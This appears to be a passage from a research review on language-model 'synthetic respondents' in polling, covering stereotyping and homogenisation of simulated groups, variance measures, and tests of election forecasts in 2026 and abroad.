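| Black Republicans | 121 | 26.9 | 50% |
| All Democrats | 7,701 | 17.6 | 90% |
| White Democrats | 4,652 | 16.5 | 90% |
| Black Democrats | 1,682 | 20.8 | 90% |

Shor and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls substantially for rare groups, but the table only partly supports this. The mean error was slightly smaller for Black Republicans than for Republicans in general. However, GPT-3.5 correctly identified the majority position on only 50 percent of policies for Black Republicans, no better than chance, compared with 80 percent for Republicans in general.

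Both results can hold if Black Republicans are more evenly divided than white Republicans. Suppose 25 percent of white Republicans and 55 percent of Black Republicans support a policy, and the model estimates zero and 30 percent. Both estimates are 25 points too low, but only the one for Black Republicans gets the majority view wrong. Chance may also have played a part, since with 121 people the survey itself has a margin of error of about 9 points and could show the wrong majority in a closely divided group.

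A model can't reliably predict the views of people with a combination of traits from data on each trait separately. Suppose 80 percent of both white and Black Democrats support a gun law, and 20 percent of white Republicans do. Race makes no difference among Democrats, so the obvious estimate for Black Republicans is 20 percent. If the true figure is 50 percent, the estimate is off by 30 points, and the other three groups' answers could not have revealed the error. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of race depends on party in this way, and the only direct evidence for it comes from Black Republicans themselves. They write little of a model's training text because there are few of them, and those who write about politics in public are probably often candidates and commentators, who may not resemble the rest.

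A model that relies mostly on party will tend to give a Black Republican the views of a typical Republican, while one that gives race too much weight will tend to give the same person the views of a typical Black voter. Verasight's first test shows some sign of the second problem, since GPT-4o-mini placed Black adults too far to the left even though their personas stated each person's party and ideology.

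Accuracy for rare groups is also hard to check. Black Republicans were 0.7 percent of the respondents in the Cooperative Election Study, so a poll of 1,000 people would include about seven. A pollster who wanted a margin of error of 5 points for them would need 384, which would take about 56,000 interviews at that rate. The number of groups grows quickly with each added trait. Three party categories, four races, four age groups, two genders and three levels of education make 288 combinations, or an average of fewer than four people in each for a poll of 1,000.

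Pollsters had this problem long before language models existed. Many use multilevel regression and poststratification, which estimates opinion in a small group partly from the few members interviewed and partly from larger groups that share some of its traits, then weights the groups by their share of the population. As Shor and colleagues point out, this too relies on assumptions that may not hold. If Black Republicans differ from what their race and party suggest, seven interviews will shift the estimate only a little in the right direction. But those seven people did answer the question, and the method gives a group's own answers more weight as the pollster interviews more of its members.

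## Exaggerated differences between groups and uniformity within them

In GPT-5.2's answers to Verasight's question about access to health care, the income groups differed too much from each other (between-group exaggeration), and members of the poorest group agreed with each other too much (within-group homogenisation). These two errors often appear together, but a model can make either one alone.

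### Splitting the variance

The total variance of a population's answers, their average squared distance from the mean, is the variance between the groups' averages plus the variance within the groups. Statisticians call the between-group share of the total eta squared:

η² = variance between groups / total variance

It is 0 if all groups have the same average, and 1 if the groups differ but everyone within each group gives the same answer.

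Suppose a country has two parties of equal size, and count support for a policy as 1 and opposition as 0. Support in each real party in the table below is 15 points from the topline, so the variance between the parties is 0.15², or 0.0225. The variance within a party with support *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which averages 0.225 across the two parties.

| | Real voters | Simulated voters |
|---|---|---|
| Support in party A | 70% | 95% |
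| Support in party B | 40% | 10% |
| Topline | 55% | 52.5% |
| Variance between parties | 0.0225 | 0.1806 |
| Variance within parties | 0.2250 | 0.0688 |
| Total variance | 0.2475 | 0.2494 |
| Share explained by party (η²) | 9% | 72% |

The model nearly triples the gap between the parties, from 30 points to 85. But the national result moves by only 2.5 points, which is within the margin of error of a poll of 1,000 people, and the total variance of the answers hardly changes. A pollster who checked only those two figures would miss the error.

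On a yes-or-no question, the overall share answering yes fixes the total variance, so a wider gap between groups always comes with less disagreement within them. On a longer scale, either error can occur without the other. Suppose two parties of equal size rate the president 70 and 40 on average on a scale from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 25 within each party. The variance is 225 between parties and 625 within them, so party explains 26 percent of the total (η² = 0.26). If a model gets both averages right but shrinks the standard deviation to 10, the variance within parties falls to 100 and party explains 69 percent. To tell which error has produced a high η², researchers therefore also need to check the gap between the averages.

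### What the errors did to research in 2023

*Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-3.5, the model that then ran ChatGPT, exaggerated differences between groups and understated variation within them. The model is long out of date, but the study remains useful because it showed how these errors would affect a researcher's conclusions. The team gave the model the traits of 7,530 people from the 2016 and 2020 ANES, including party and ideology, and simulated nearly everyone 30 times. Each synthetic respondent rated groups such as liberals, Muslims and the Republican Party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

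All eleven simulated averages were within one standard deviation of the human average, and their order was mostly right. But simulated Democrats liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats do, and simulated Republicans were also too extreme, especially Black Republicans. These errors were 10 to 20 points. The simulated answers also varied too little, most of all in ratings of racial and religious groups.

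Both errors make a survey look easier than it is. Suppose a researcher wants to test whether partisan hostility has grown since 2012, when Americans rated their own party 47.4 points warmer than the other one. The number of interviews needed is roughly proportional to

(standard deviation / size of the change)²

In the human data, the change was 7.8 points and the standard deviation 31.4, so the researcher needs 129 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. In the ChatGPT data, the change was 12.5 points and the standard deviation 16.1, so the same calculation gives a sample of only 16. A survey of 16 real people would have only about a 15 percent chance of detecting the real change.

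Bisbee and colleagues also ran 22 regressions to see which traits go with warmer or colder feelings. The human and simulated coefficients differed significantly in 48 percent of cases, whereas chance alone would produce about 5 percent. Of the coefficients that differed, 32 percent had the opposite sign. The simulated coefficients matched the human ones best for ideology. They tended to be too strong for party and were much less reliable for other traits, such as race and age.

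The results also changed over three months. The team ran a simpler version of the prompt in April, June and July 2023, and OpenAI updated the model on June 25. The June ratings differed from the April ones by no more than the model's ordinary randomness would explain. The July ratings followed the line

July rating = 19 + 0.75 × April rating

so a group rated 0 in April would get about 19 in July, and one rated 100 would get about 94. Anyone who had used the model to track hostility that summer would have reported a thaw that came from a software update.

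The model may have copied the exaggeration from people. *Supporting Information for Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024) reports a reviewer's point that people also think their opponents are more extreme than they are. A prompt that begins "You are a Republican" might therefore produce an outsider's idea of a Republican. When the researchers began the persona with "I am" instead, the polarization was less exaggerated, but the average error of the ratings increased. This result is consistent with the reviewer's idea but doesn't prove it.

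### How much identity explains in newer models

Chen and colleagues, whose July 2026 benchmark compared Claude and Llama models with simple lookup tables, also measured how strongly a person's traits determine the answers. Their stereotyping index is

stereotyping index = η² in the model − η² among people

A positive value means that the trait explains more of the variation among synthetic respondents than among real ones. Political views explain about 10 percent of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among Americans, but 60 to 69 percent in the models. For confidence in banks, they explain 1.5 percent of the variation among Americans and up to 67 percent in the models. The share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in banks ranges only from 13 to 24 percent across seven political categories.

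Those two questions are extreme cases. Across all the American questions and traits for which the index could be calculated, the median excess was between 3 and 10 percentage points, depending on the model and prompt. Part of this excess may come from the sample sizes. Chen and colleagues took the human figures from entire surveys but had the models answer for only about 100 people per question, and chance differences between groups are larger in small samples. Even if seven groups had the same distribution of opinions, group membership would still appear to explain about 6 percent of the variance in a sample of 100.

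Chance cannot explain the largest errors. Across the international sample, people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points on whether individuals or the government should be responsible for providing for everyone, but the simulated gap was 74 points. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the typical gap between the highest and lowest group was 2.3 times the real one on the American questions and 2.5 times on the international ones, although small samples inflate these ratios too. The larger models were no better on this measure. Sonnet had a higher median index than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in both surveys, however the question was asked.

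Chen and colleagues describe their finding as the opposite of flattening, which is correct if flattening means erasing the differences between groups. But many authors use the word to mean erasing the differences within a group, which also raises η².

### Answers that fit the profile too well

In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) separate the two errors more clearly. (Florès is also affiliated with the firm FlashInsight.) They built personas for 14,000 European Social Survey respondents, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona contained 31 facts: the person's country; nine facts about their circumstances, such as age, health and how well they managed on their income; and their answers to 21 questions about personal values. In October 2026, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 attitude questions as each person.

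For humans and models alike, a regression then predicted the answers from the 31 facts. *R*² is the share of a source's own variance that the regression explains. Because the models' answers varied less overall, Suchecki and Florès converted the result to a common scale on which the variance of the human answers is 1:

persona-explained variance = *R*² × Var(simulated answers) / Var(human answers)

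| Average over 15 questions | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |
| Explained by the persona | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Not explained | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |

GPT-5-mini's answers varied only about 60 percent as much as people's, yet the persona accounted for 2.4 times as much variation, and 3.2 times as much for Gemini. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination. Most of the missing variation was disagreement between people with the same profile. Some of that disagreement in the human data comes from carelessness or passing mood, but the difference between people and models persisted when the researchers allowed for unreliable human answers.

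Asking a model the same question repeatedly restores little of the missing disagreement. When GPT-5-mini answered three times for each of 1,000 personas, the variation between runs was only 12 percent of the variation among real people that the persona does not explain. On some questions, the models also gave similar answers across personas. A third of real respondents said they were "quite interested" in politics, compared with 80 percent of Gemini's synthetic respondents and 89 percent of GPT-5-mini's. One in five real respondents said they had no interest at all, an answer that almost no synthetic respondent gave.

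The models relied heavily on whichever fact about a person was closest in meaning to the question. For the question on personal responsibility for climate change, how much someone cares for nature accounted for 62 percent of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers and 25 percent in people's. For the question on reducing income differences, belief in equal treatment accounted for 67 percent for the model and 14 percent for people. The best single predictor of people's answers to both questions was their country, which has no obvious link in meaning to either. The prompt always listed the values last, just before the question, which may have increased their influence.

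Simulated environmentalists express concern about the climate more consistently than real ones do. Real people may fail to apply a value they hold, or weigh it against something the survey didn't ask about. The model has little besides the 31 facts in a persona to base its answers on, and those facts leave out whatever could explain an unexpected answer.

### Caricature and sameness in written answers

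Answers on a scale can show that simulated members of a group agree too much, and written answers also show what they agree about. In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) had GPT-4 write online comments as 15 kinds of people, 100 for each kind of person on each topic. They then tested the comments for caricature, which they define as exaggerating the features that set a subject apart.

This definition has two parts, and Cheng and colleagues tested each separately. They first trained a program to distinguish comments written as, say, a conservative from comments on the same topic written simply as "a person". It did better than chance for every persona, which is no fault in itself, since groups do differ. To measure exaggeration, they built a scale with the model's typical words about the topic at one end and its typical words for the persona at the other. If *s* is how close a text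 lies to the persona end,

exaggeration = [*s*(persona on topic) − *s*(no persona, on topic)] / [*s*(persona, no topic) − *s*(no persona, on topic)]

A score near 0 means the comment is about the topic, and a score near 1 means it is mostly about the writer's identity. For instance, when GPT-4 was asked to write about computers and electronics, it wrote about identity and activism if the persona was a nonbinary person, and about devices if the persona was a person with no stated identity.

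Nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest average caricature scores. General, uncontroversial topics such as health or relationships produced more caricature than specific ones. Contentious Pew questions in an interview format scored about as low as specific topics, which is somewhat reassuring for polling. But a low score does not rule out stereotypes. Comments written as a woman scored low, yet one of them praised a new vacuum cleaner when no topic had been given.

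The scores compare GPT-4's writing only with its other writing. Some real nonbinary people might also bring up identity when discussing computers, but *CoMPosT* has no human comments to show how many do.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) recruited 3,200 Americans for *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, which covers 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. Some participants answered open questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of a different group would. The researchers then checked which kind of human answer was more similar to the texts generated by four models from 2023, including GPT-4.

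When asked what it is like to belong to a group, the models often answered like outsiders imitating its members. Six measures and four models gave 24 comparisons per group. The model's text was significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 23 comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for nonbinary people. On political questions, the same was true in most comparisons for nonbinary people, people with impaired vision, women and Generation Z, but in only 15 of 48 for white people. One answer about immigration, written as a person with impaired vision, began by saying that the writer could not see the border.

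Wang and colleagues trace this to the training text. Writers seldom state their own race or disability, so a passage that mentions blindness may well come from someone who can see. White people rarely mention being white, which could explain why a "white person" persona sounds like someone outside the group on some questions.

The models' answers were also less varied than real group members' answers for nearly every group, model and measure. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of the five points on a scale. Many simulated nonbinary people complained that others ignored their pronouns, as if all nonbinary people used the same ones. Real participants pointed out that nonbinary people use different pronouns and disagree about who counts as nonbinary.

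Wang and colleagues attribute this sameness within groups to pretraining, which they think rewards a model for giving the most likely answer. But pretraining rewards a model for matching how often each answer appears in its training text, so instruction tuning is a more plausible cause. If so, the sameness may be more avoidable than they suggest, though a pretrained model would still reproduce what outsiders write about a group.

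Models may also exaggerate uniformity more for some groups than for others. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), a survey, cites a study by Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) in which models described socially subordinate groups more uniformly than dominant ones, particularly when the groups were racial. This evidence comes from written portraits and doesn't establish the same pattern for answers to multiple-choice polls, which involve different tasks and measures.

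### Harm when the averages are right

If half of a city's blind residents love a new bus system and half cannot use it, a synthetic sample in which they are all lukewarm may have the right average but miss the half who need help.

Wang and colleagues argue that such errors also do harm by continuing a history of other people speaking for marginalised groups. Researchers have studied blindness by blindfolding sighted people, who do not get around the way blind people do. Relatives and carers of autistic people have pressed for medical treatment when many autistic people wanted accommodation and less stigma. A synthetic sample built from outsiders' text could likewise substitute outsiders' views for a group's own on a large scale, and the group's members would have no chance to object.

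Uniform portraits of a group can also hide minorities within it, such as Black women among women. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* mentions research suggesting that people become less prejudiced when they hear a group described as diverse, so uniform descriptions could increase prejudice. On political parties, Bisbee and colleagues warn that their synthetic data made American society look more hostile than it is. These problems can arise even when the group's average is correct.

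Wang and colleagues argue that the harm depends on what the synthetic answers are for. They accept that simulation may be justified for pilot studies, when interviews would cost too much, or when the material could distress participants. They consider it most harmful when the question is about what it is like to belong to a group, because only members can give a true answer. But they found little sign that models sounded like outsiders when judging whether a message was offensive.

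Some remedies help a little. Giving the model a name common among Black Americans, such as Darnell Pierre, often brought its answers closer to those of Black participants than the label "Black man" did. Names helped less for white personas. Raising the temperature made GPT-4 incoherent before its answers became as varied as people's on most measures. A designer who only wants many different ideas may not need to mention race or gender, since random personal details, such as having a cat, usually produced more variety. Cheng and colleagues recommend asking about specific topics.

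This reply is persuasive when real interviews follow, because the participants can then contradict the simulation. But it is weak when a synthetic sample replaces the only interviews a small group would have had, since nobody would find out whether the remedy worked. The case for harm is also incomplete, because these studies measured how simulated answers differ from human ones. The claim that the differences hurt people rests on historical parallels, not on observed effects.

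### Why some studies find groups too far apart and others too close

Chen and colleagues found exaggerated differences between groups almost everywhere, and Pew's digital twins tended to exaggerate them too. But da Silva and colleagues found that simulated groups usually differed too little. Ratto found both errors, depending on the topic.

Suchecki and Florès found the same mixture in a single study. They estimated the average human answer for each persona and then measured how much the model's answer changed when that average rose by one point. This slope is 1 when the model reproduces the real differences at their true size, higher when it exaggerates them, and lower when it understates them.

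| Question | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Most people can be trusted | 2.01 | 1.09 |
| Satisfaction with life | 1.55 | 1.14 |
| Children should learn obedience | 1.44 | 1.28 |
| Allow immigrants of another ethnic group | 1.03 | 0.66 |
| People mostly try to be helpful | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| Interest in politics | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Average of 15 questions | 1.15 | 0.91 |

The average slopes are close to 1 even though the persona explains two to three times as much variation as it should. This can happen because a model can also produce differences that don't exist among real people. If young and old people agree on something but the simulated young and old disagree, the persona explains more of the simulated variation, while the slope may not change. The published slopes imply that only about half of Gemini's persona-driven variation, and a little over two-fifths of GPT-5-mini's,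 follows the pattern among people. The rest consists of differences between personas that real people with those traits do not show.

Results therefore depend partly on the measure, since one that counts every difference between groups will report more exaggeration than one that tracks only the real differences. Sample size can also skew results in opposite directions. Small simulated samples, like those in Chen and colleagues' benchmark, make models look too divided. Da Silva and colleagues split their human respondents into as many as several hundred groups, and if chance made some of the small groups look more distinct than they are, the models would look too uniform in comparison.

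The way a model is asked for answers does not explain the conflict by itself. If models exaggerated only because they had to give one answer per person, asking for percentages should remove the exaggeration. Chen and colleagues tried both methods, and the median stereotyping index stayed positive. For Llama 70B on the international questions, it fell from 0.136 to 0.054 when the model gave percentages, but for Claude Sonnet on the American questions, it rose from 0.081 to 0.104.

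Whether simulated groups differ too much or too little clearly depends partly on the topic. With the same personas and prompt, Gemini doubled the real differences on trust and nearly erased those on interest in politics. But topic alone doesn't explain the errors. Da Silva and colleagues found that simulated groups differed too little on happiness, whereas both of Suchecki and Florès's models exaggerated differences in life satisfaction, a closely related subject. Results also vary by model. On trust, GPT-5-mini's slope was nearly right, while Gemini's was twice the correct size. Even an update to one model can change the result, as it did for ChatGPT in 2023.

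Differences in what the personas included may explain the contrast between the results for happiness and life satisfaction. Da Silva and colleagues defined their groups by traits such as age, education and marital status. Suchecki and Florès's personas also included health and feelings about income, which are much closer in meaning to life satisfaction. A model might exaggerate differences when the persona contains a fact that seems to imply an answer, and give everyone nearly the same answer when it does not.

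Suchecki and Florès ran an experiment that bears on this idea. For each question, they removed the three facts that had influenced GPT-5-mini most and had it answer again for 1,000 personas. On life satisfaction, about 90 percent of the persona-explained variance disappeared and the answers bunched together, as the idea predicts. Over all 15 questions, persona-explained variance fell by about half, and the share of answers that went to the most popular option rose from 45 to 55 percent. Removing detail reduced the exaggerated differences between groups but made the answers more uniform. But on both questions about immigration, the persona explained more variance after the three facts were gone, because the model now relied on other facts, such as openness to new experiences. The large invented gap on confidence in banks doesn't fit the idea well either, since political views are hardly an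 answer to a question about banks.

None of these studies varied elicitation, topic, model and persona detail together against the same human answers, so they do not show how much each contributes. For now, a pollster cannot correct a synthetic sample by shrinking every group difference by the same proportion. Halving them all would bring Gemini's differences on trust to about the right size, but it would also shrink its differences on interest in politics from less than a third of the real ones to less than a sixth.

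## Predicting votes, new events and other countries

An election result is a more reliable standard for judging synthetic answers than a poll, but the model's training data may already include the result of a past election.

### Why matching a past election proves little

After an election, journalists and researchers publish the official result, polls that break the vote down by age, race and education, and articles about why each group voted as it did. All of this can end up in a model's training text. A test on that election is then contaminated, meaning that the training text contained the answers or strong hints about them. The problem extends beyond elections, and Morris and colleagues point out that pollsters have published thousands of results about Trump that models can learn from.

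Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, measured how much a model can know before it sees any persona. They wrote personas in Czech for 3,880 survey respondents, using ten facts about each, such as age, education, district, household income and interest in politics. Four OpenAI models estimated the probability that each person had voted in the 2021 Czech parliamentary election and, if so, the probability that the person chose each party. The researchers then combined the two:

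party's vote share = Σ P(voted) × P(party | voted) / Σ P(voted)

The sums run over all the personas, so people who probably stayed at home count for little.

The best models came within about 2.5 percentage points of the official result on average, roughly as close as the last polls before the election. But the models' training text ran to at least October 2023, two years after the vote. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 for the result directly, without personas, its average error was only 0.5 points.

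The simulated voters were therefore less accurate than the model's recall of the result. This suggests that the models did not copy the national result into every persona, but it does not show that they worked out how people would vote. Czech journalists write thousands of articles about each election that connect demographic traits with party choice, and a model could have learned the 2021 connections from that year's coverage. For this reason, Neruda and colleagues call elections a uniquely favorable case. They present their method as a way to study what models have absorbed and do not recommend it for forecasting.

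An average error of 2.5 points is also less impressive when there are nine options. If a model put one party 11 points too high, another 11 points too low and the other seven exactly right, the average error would be 2.4 points.

Some models can reproduce past election results. A model tested in *Algorithmic Fidelity of Large Language Models in Generating Synthetic German Public Opinions* (2024) gave the Social Democrats 20.5 percent in the 2017 German election, the far-right AfD 12.6 percent and the Free Democrats 10.7 percent, all correct to one decimal place. Asking a model for the result is an easy first check for contamination. But a model that can't reproduce the result may still have learned from articles about the election.

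Researchers can avoid contamination by using a model whose training text ended before the election, as the founding study did for 2020, but that text also contains nothing about the campaign. Argyle told the student newspaper The Daily Universe, in *BYU study suggests AI can predict election outcomes*, that a fixed training text limits the method's usefulness for real-time polling. Researchers can instead make a forecast with a current model before the election and leave the forecast unchanged.

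### Fourteen Senate races in 2026

In Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, Morris, Leff and Enns tested synthetic polls on 14 competitive US Senate races in the November 2026 midterms. For each state, they drew 1,000 personas from a population frame with 21 million cells, each a different combination of traits. They had adjusted the frame to match the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures for party identification. GPT-6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, supplied vote probabilities for each persona. The researchers froze the forecasts five weeks before Election Day and compared them with polling averages from the same date.

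They scored both on the two-party margin, the gap between the Democrat and the Republican when other candidates are left out. The main measure was the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared miss. It gives large misses more weight than a simple average would.

| | Synthetic sample | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE (points) | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Average lean toward Republicans (points) | 5.7 | 3.8 |
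| Error after subtracting the lean (points) | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The third row follows from the first two, because

RMSE² = (average error)² + (standard deviation of the errors)²

About two-thirds of the difference in squared error comes from the synthetic sample's larger Republican lean. With only 14 races, the remaining difference, 6.0 points against 5.1, could be due to chance, and so could the one extra correctly predicted winner. All 14 races took place on the same day in the same national mood, so they are closer to one independent observation of the lean than to 14.

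The polls were a relatively weak benchmark in 2026. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did in 2026*, found that Democrats beat their final polling averages by 3.5 points across Senate, House and governor races and the national House vote, compared with a typical miss of about 2.8 points since 1998. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, reports that Democrats won all six Senate races that forecasters rated as toss-ups and took a 56–44 majority. Any method that leaned Republican was therefore likely to call some close races wrongly. Accuracy also varied widely among pollsters. In those six races, the final New York Times/Siena polls missed the margin by 2.1 points on average, while Emerson's missed by 7.2 in the four it covered.

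Morris blames most of the polling error on turnout. Pollsters reached a politically representative sample but misjudged who would vote, especially when they relied heavily on past voting. Trump won the 2024 two-party vote by 1.5 points, but the people who turned out in 2026 had favored Harris by about 5 points in 2024. This may also help explain the synthetic sample's lean, since its frame matched the 2024 result. Unless GPT-6 Sol correctly predicted which Trump voters would stay home, the simulated electorate would contain too many Trump voters.

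The researchers also compared the simulated groups with the Voter Poll, a large survey of people who voted in 2026. The correlation was 0.79. GPT-6 Sol got the direction of most differences between groups right but made them too small. GPT-5.2 had made the opposite error, greatly exaggerating a modest income gap in access to health care. GPT-6 Sol's errors were largest for young voters, independents who lean toward neither party, and people who had not voted in 2024.

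Human respondents were much more informative about the last of these groups, because they could tell pollsters which party they would choose, which a model could not have inferred from their voting record. In the Voter Poll, people who had skipped 2024 but voted in 2026 favored Democrats by 71 to 25 percent. In Morris's own final poll, which used Verasight's respondents, people who had skipped 2024 but said they would definitely vote favored Democrats by 70 to 22 percent.

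The test has several limitations. The researchers used preliminary returns from November 5, two days after the election, so the exact errors may change as officials finish counting. Verasight sells human surveys and has advertised that national polls using its data came closer to the House result than the polling averages did. It also contributed data to the Voter Poll, so the standard for the group comparisons is not fully independent. Verasight built the synthetic method that lost, and a company that sells synthetic samples might build a better one. However, freezing the forecasts prevented anyone from adjusting them to fit the outcome.

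### A House forecast that missed in the other direction

*Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026, *PS: Political Science & Politics*) used more elaborate personas to forecast the national House vote. Each persona had a biography and memories of important events, and some also received news. The model then worked through the stages that survey researchers think people go through when answering a question, first on whether to vote and then on whom to vote for. Multilevel regression and poststratification turned the answers into national and district estimates.

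The simulated voters gave Democrats a lead of 18.7 points, 10 points more than the polling average of 8.7. Jonaitis and colleagues list leftward bias among the method's persistent problems. But Morris's count on November 13 had Democrats on track to win the House vote by about 14 points. If that holds, the synthetic forecast overstated the Democratic lead by about 4.7 points and the polling average understated it by about 5.3, making the synthetic forecast slightly more accurate.

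This success may be luck. A method that always puts Democrats far ahead of their polls will do well when polls underestimate them, as they did in 2026 for the first time since 2012. In the elections from 2014 to 2024 in which polls overestimated Democrats, the same 10-point shift would have made the forecast worse than the polls. To distinguish skill from a constant lean toward Democrats, researchers would need forecasts from several elections in which the polls erred in different directions.

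Personas with only demographic facts produced a smaller Democratic lead than more detailed ones, and personas given news produced a larger lead than those without it, though with substantial uncertainty. The study covers a single weekly wave and does not isolate every component, so it cannot show which additions brought the estimate closer to the result and which made it overshoot.

The political lean of language models probably doesn't explain all of the error in the two forecasts. One was 5.7 points too Republican in a set of Senate races, and the other was almost 5 points too Democratic in the national House vote. They covered different contests, but the opposite errors suggest that the population frame, the persona and the news supplied to it can affect a forecast more than a model's default opinions do.

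### Events after the training cutoff

An election missing from a model's training data is only partly new, because the parties are familiar and most people vote for the same one as last time. A war or a pandemic, however, can raise questions that nobody has answered before.

*Demonstrations of the Potential of AI-based Political Issue Polling* (Sanders, Ulinich and Schneier, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 on seven questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, which took place a year after the model's training text ended in September 2021. For each combination of ideology, age, gender and race, GPT-3.5 wrote 100 letters to the editor on each question and scored the writer's position in each letter. The 56,000 answers cost about $18.

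On some familiar issues, the model ranked and spaced the five ideological groups very well, with correlations to the real group averages of 0.98 for a total ban on abortion and 0.97 for approval of the Supreme Court. The model failed on whether the United States should stay out of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Real Americans broadly supported some kind of involvement, and liberals and conservatives hardly differed. The synthetic respondents were much less supportive and much more divided, and the very liberal ones opposed involvement. In one letter, written as a young liberal man, the model objected to the United States acting as the world's police.

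Sanders and colleagues trace the error to the left's opposition to earlier wars, such as the invasion of Iraq. The prompt named Russia's invasion of Ukraine and its year but gave no other details, so GPT-3.5 had no information about the reports of Russian atrocities or about a Democratic president championing Ukraine's cause.

Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans (2024), in *In Silico Sociology*, had more success with an older model, the original GPT-3. They used it to simulate opinions about COVID-19, although its training text ended in October 2019, before the disease was known. Half of the prompts began by describing a lifelong Republican who was proud to have voted for Trump and thought Democrats had been a disaster for the country, and the other half described a Democrat with the opposite views. The researchers then introduced the pandemic as one of the biggest political issues, mentioned "a lot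 of controversy" about a subject such as mask mandates, and ended the prompt with a phrase like "I believe this is a" for GPT-3 to complete.

The study covered 49 issues in 179 wordings. GPT-3 completed each wording 500 times as a liberal and 500 times as a conservative, for a total of 179,000 answers. A program scored each answer by whether its meaning was closer to phrases such as "good idea" or to phrases such as "bad idea". The researchers counted a forecast as correct if simulated liberals and conservatives differed in the same direction as real ones in later surveys. GPT-3 was correct in 84 percent of cases, far more often than expected by chance.

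The direction of these differences was not obvious before the pandemic. Republicans had worried more than Democrats about Ebola in 2014, and psychologists have linked conservatism to fear of contamination. Liberals had a history of distrusting vaccines and the companies that make them. GPT-3 nevertheless associated liberals with vaccination, masks and lockdowns, and conservatives with personal choice. But it wrongly made simulated conservatives more willing than simulated liberals to require proof of vaccination on planes and in bars, and more likely to call the virus dangerous.

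The two studies differ partly because they scored the models differently. Sanders and colleagues compared levels of support, while Kozlowski and colleagues scored only the direction of the partisan gap. If real support for a mandate is 85 percent among liberals and 40 percent among conservatives, a model that estimates 52 and 50 percent is correct by the Kozlowski measure. The COVID-19 test also compared each forecast with a partisan gap that surveys had already found, so it would not penalize a model for expecting partisan conflict on every subject, the mistake GPT-3.5 made on Ukraine.

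The researchers also knew how the pandemic had turned out when they wrote the prompts. They could ask about mask mandates and school closures because people had argued about them, and they told GPT-3 that each issue was controversial. An analyst in 2019 would have had to guess which issues people would argue about.

The events also differed. Pandemic rules set government protection against individual freedom, as gun control and health insurance had before. Kozlowski and colleagues conclude that COVID-19 pushed American politics further in the direction it was already heading. The war in Ukraine instead led liberals to favor involvement in a foreign conflict. The Supreme Court result fits this explanation. The court overturned the constitutional right to abortion in June 2022, nine months after GPT-3.5's cutoff. But the ruling deepened a familiar division, and the model still placed the ideological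 groups correctly.

A pollster cannot tell in advance whether opinion on a new issue will follow old divisions, and it may do so only later. Sanders and colleagues note that a survey taken a few months afterwards might have shown conservatives splitting over Ukraine. In Verasight's tests of newer models, Morris and colleagues found that simulated answers could approximate responses to the most common poll questions but failed on most novel ones. Current models are far more capable than GPT-3.5 and can search for news, but they cannot work out what party leaders will say about an event next month.

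### Countries with more parties and less text

American elections are unusually easy to simulate. Party identification nearly determines how a person votes, and even when a persona omits it, the model has to choose between only two major parties. Suppose a model uses personas to place 90 percent of voters on the correct side of politics. With one party on each side, it predicts 90 percent of votes correctly. If each side has three parties and the model picks the correct one for half of the voters it placed correctly, it predicts only 45 percent.

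Voters also move between neighboring parties more easily than across the main divide. Late in the 2021 Czech campaign, about 370,000 people switched from one coalition opposed to the prime minister, Andrej Babiš, to another that seemed better placed to win, although their age, education and income stayed the same. The models in the Czech study correctly grouped these two coalitions together, but projecting seats also requires an accurate split between them. Small errors matter too, because a Czech party needs 5 percent of the vote to enter parliament.

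In *Vox Populi, Vox AI?*, von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to predict the votes of personas copied from German survey respondents. The journal version, published in 2025, reports that the model favored the Greens and the Left party. It captured the tendencies of "typical" voters but missed more complex reasons for choosing a party. An urban graduate who votes for the conservatives, for example, would be hard to identify from typical voting patterns.

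The models' own lean is another possible reason for the Green and Left bias. *LLMs' Leaning in European Elections* (2025) had models vote in simulated European elections without a detailed persona and found the same left-wing preference already known from American elections. It also reports that models, GPT-4o in particular, were more likely to refuse to vote when asked to impersonate a certain type of person. The two explanations can both be true, since a model has to base its vote on something else when a persona contains little information about party choice.

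Von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz then worked with a fourth researcher on *United in Diversity?*, which used GPT to predict the 2024 European Parliament election. Because this single election covered many party systems and languages, it allowed a more direct comparison between countries. Neruda and colleagues report that demographic personas alone performed poorly and that their accuracy varied across countries and languages. A vendor that has tested a method in one European country therefore cannot assume it will work in another.

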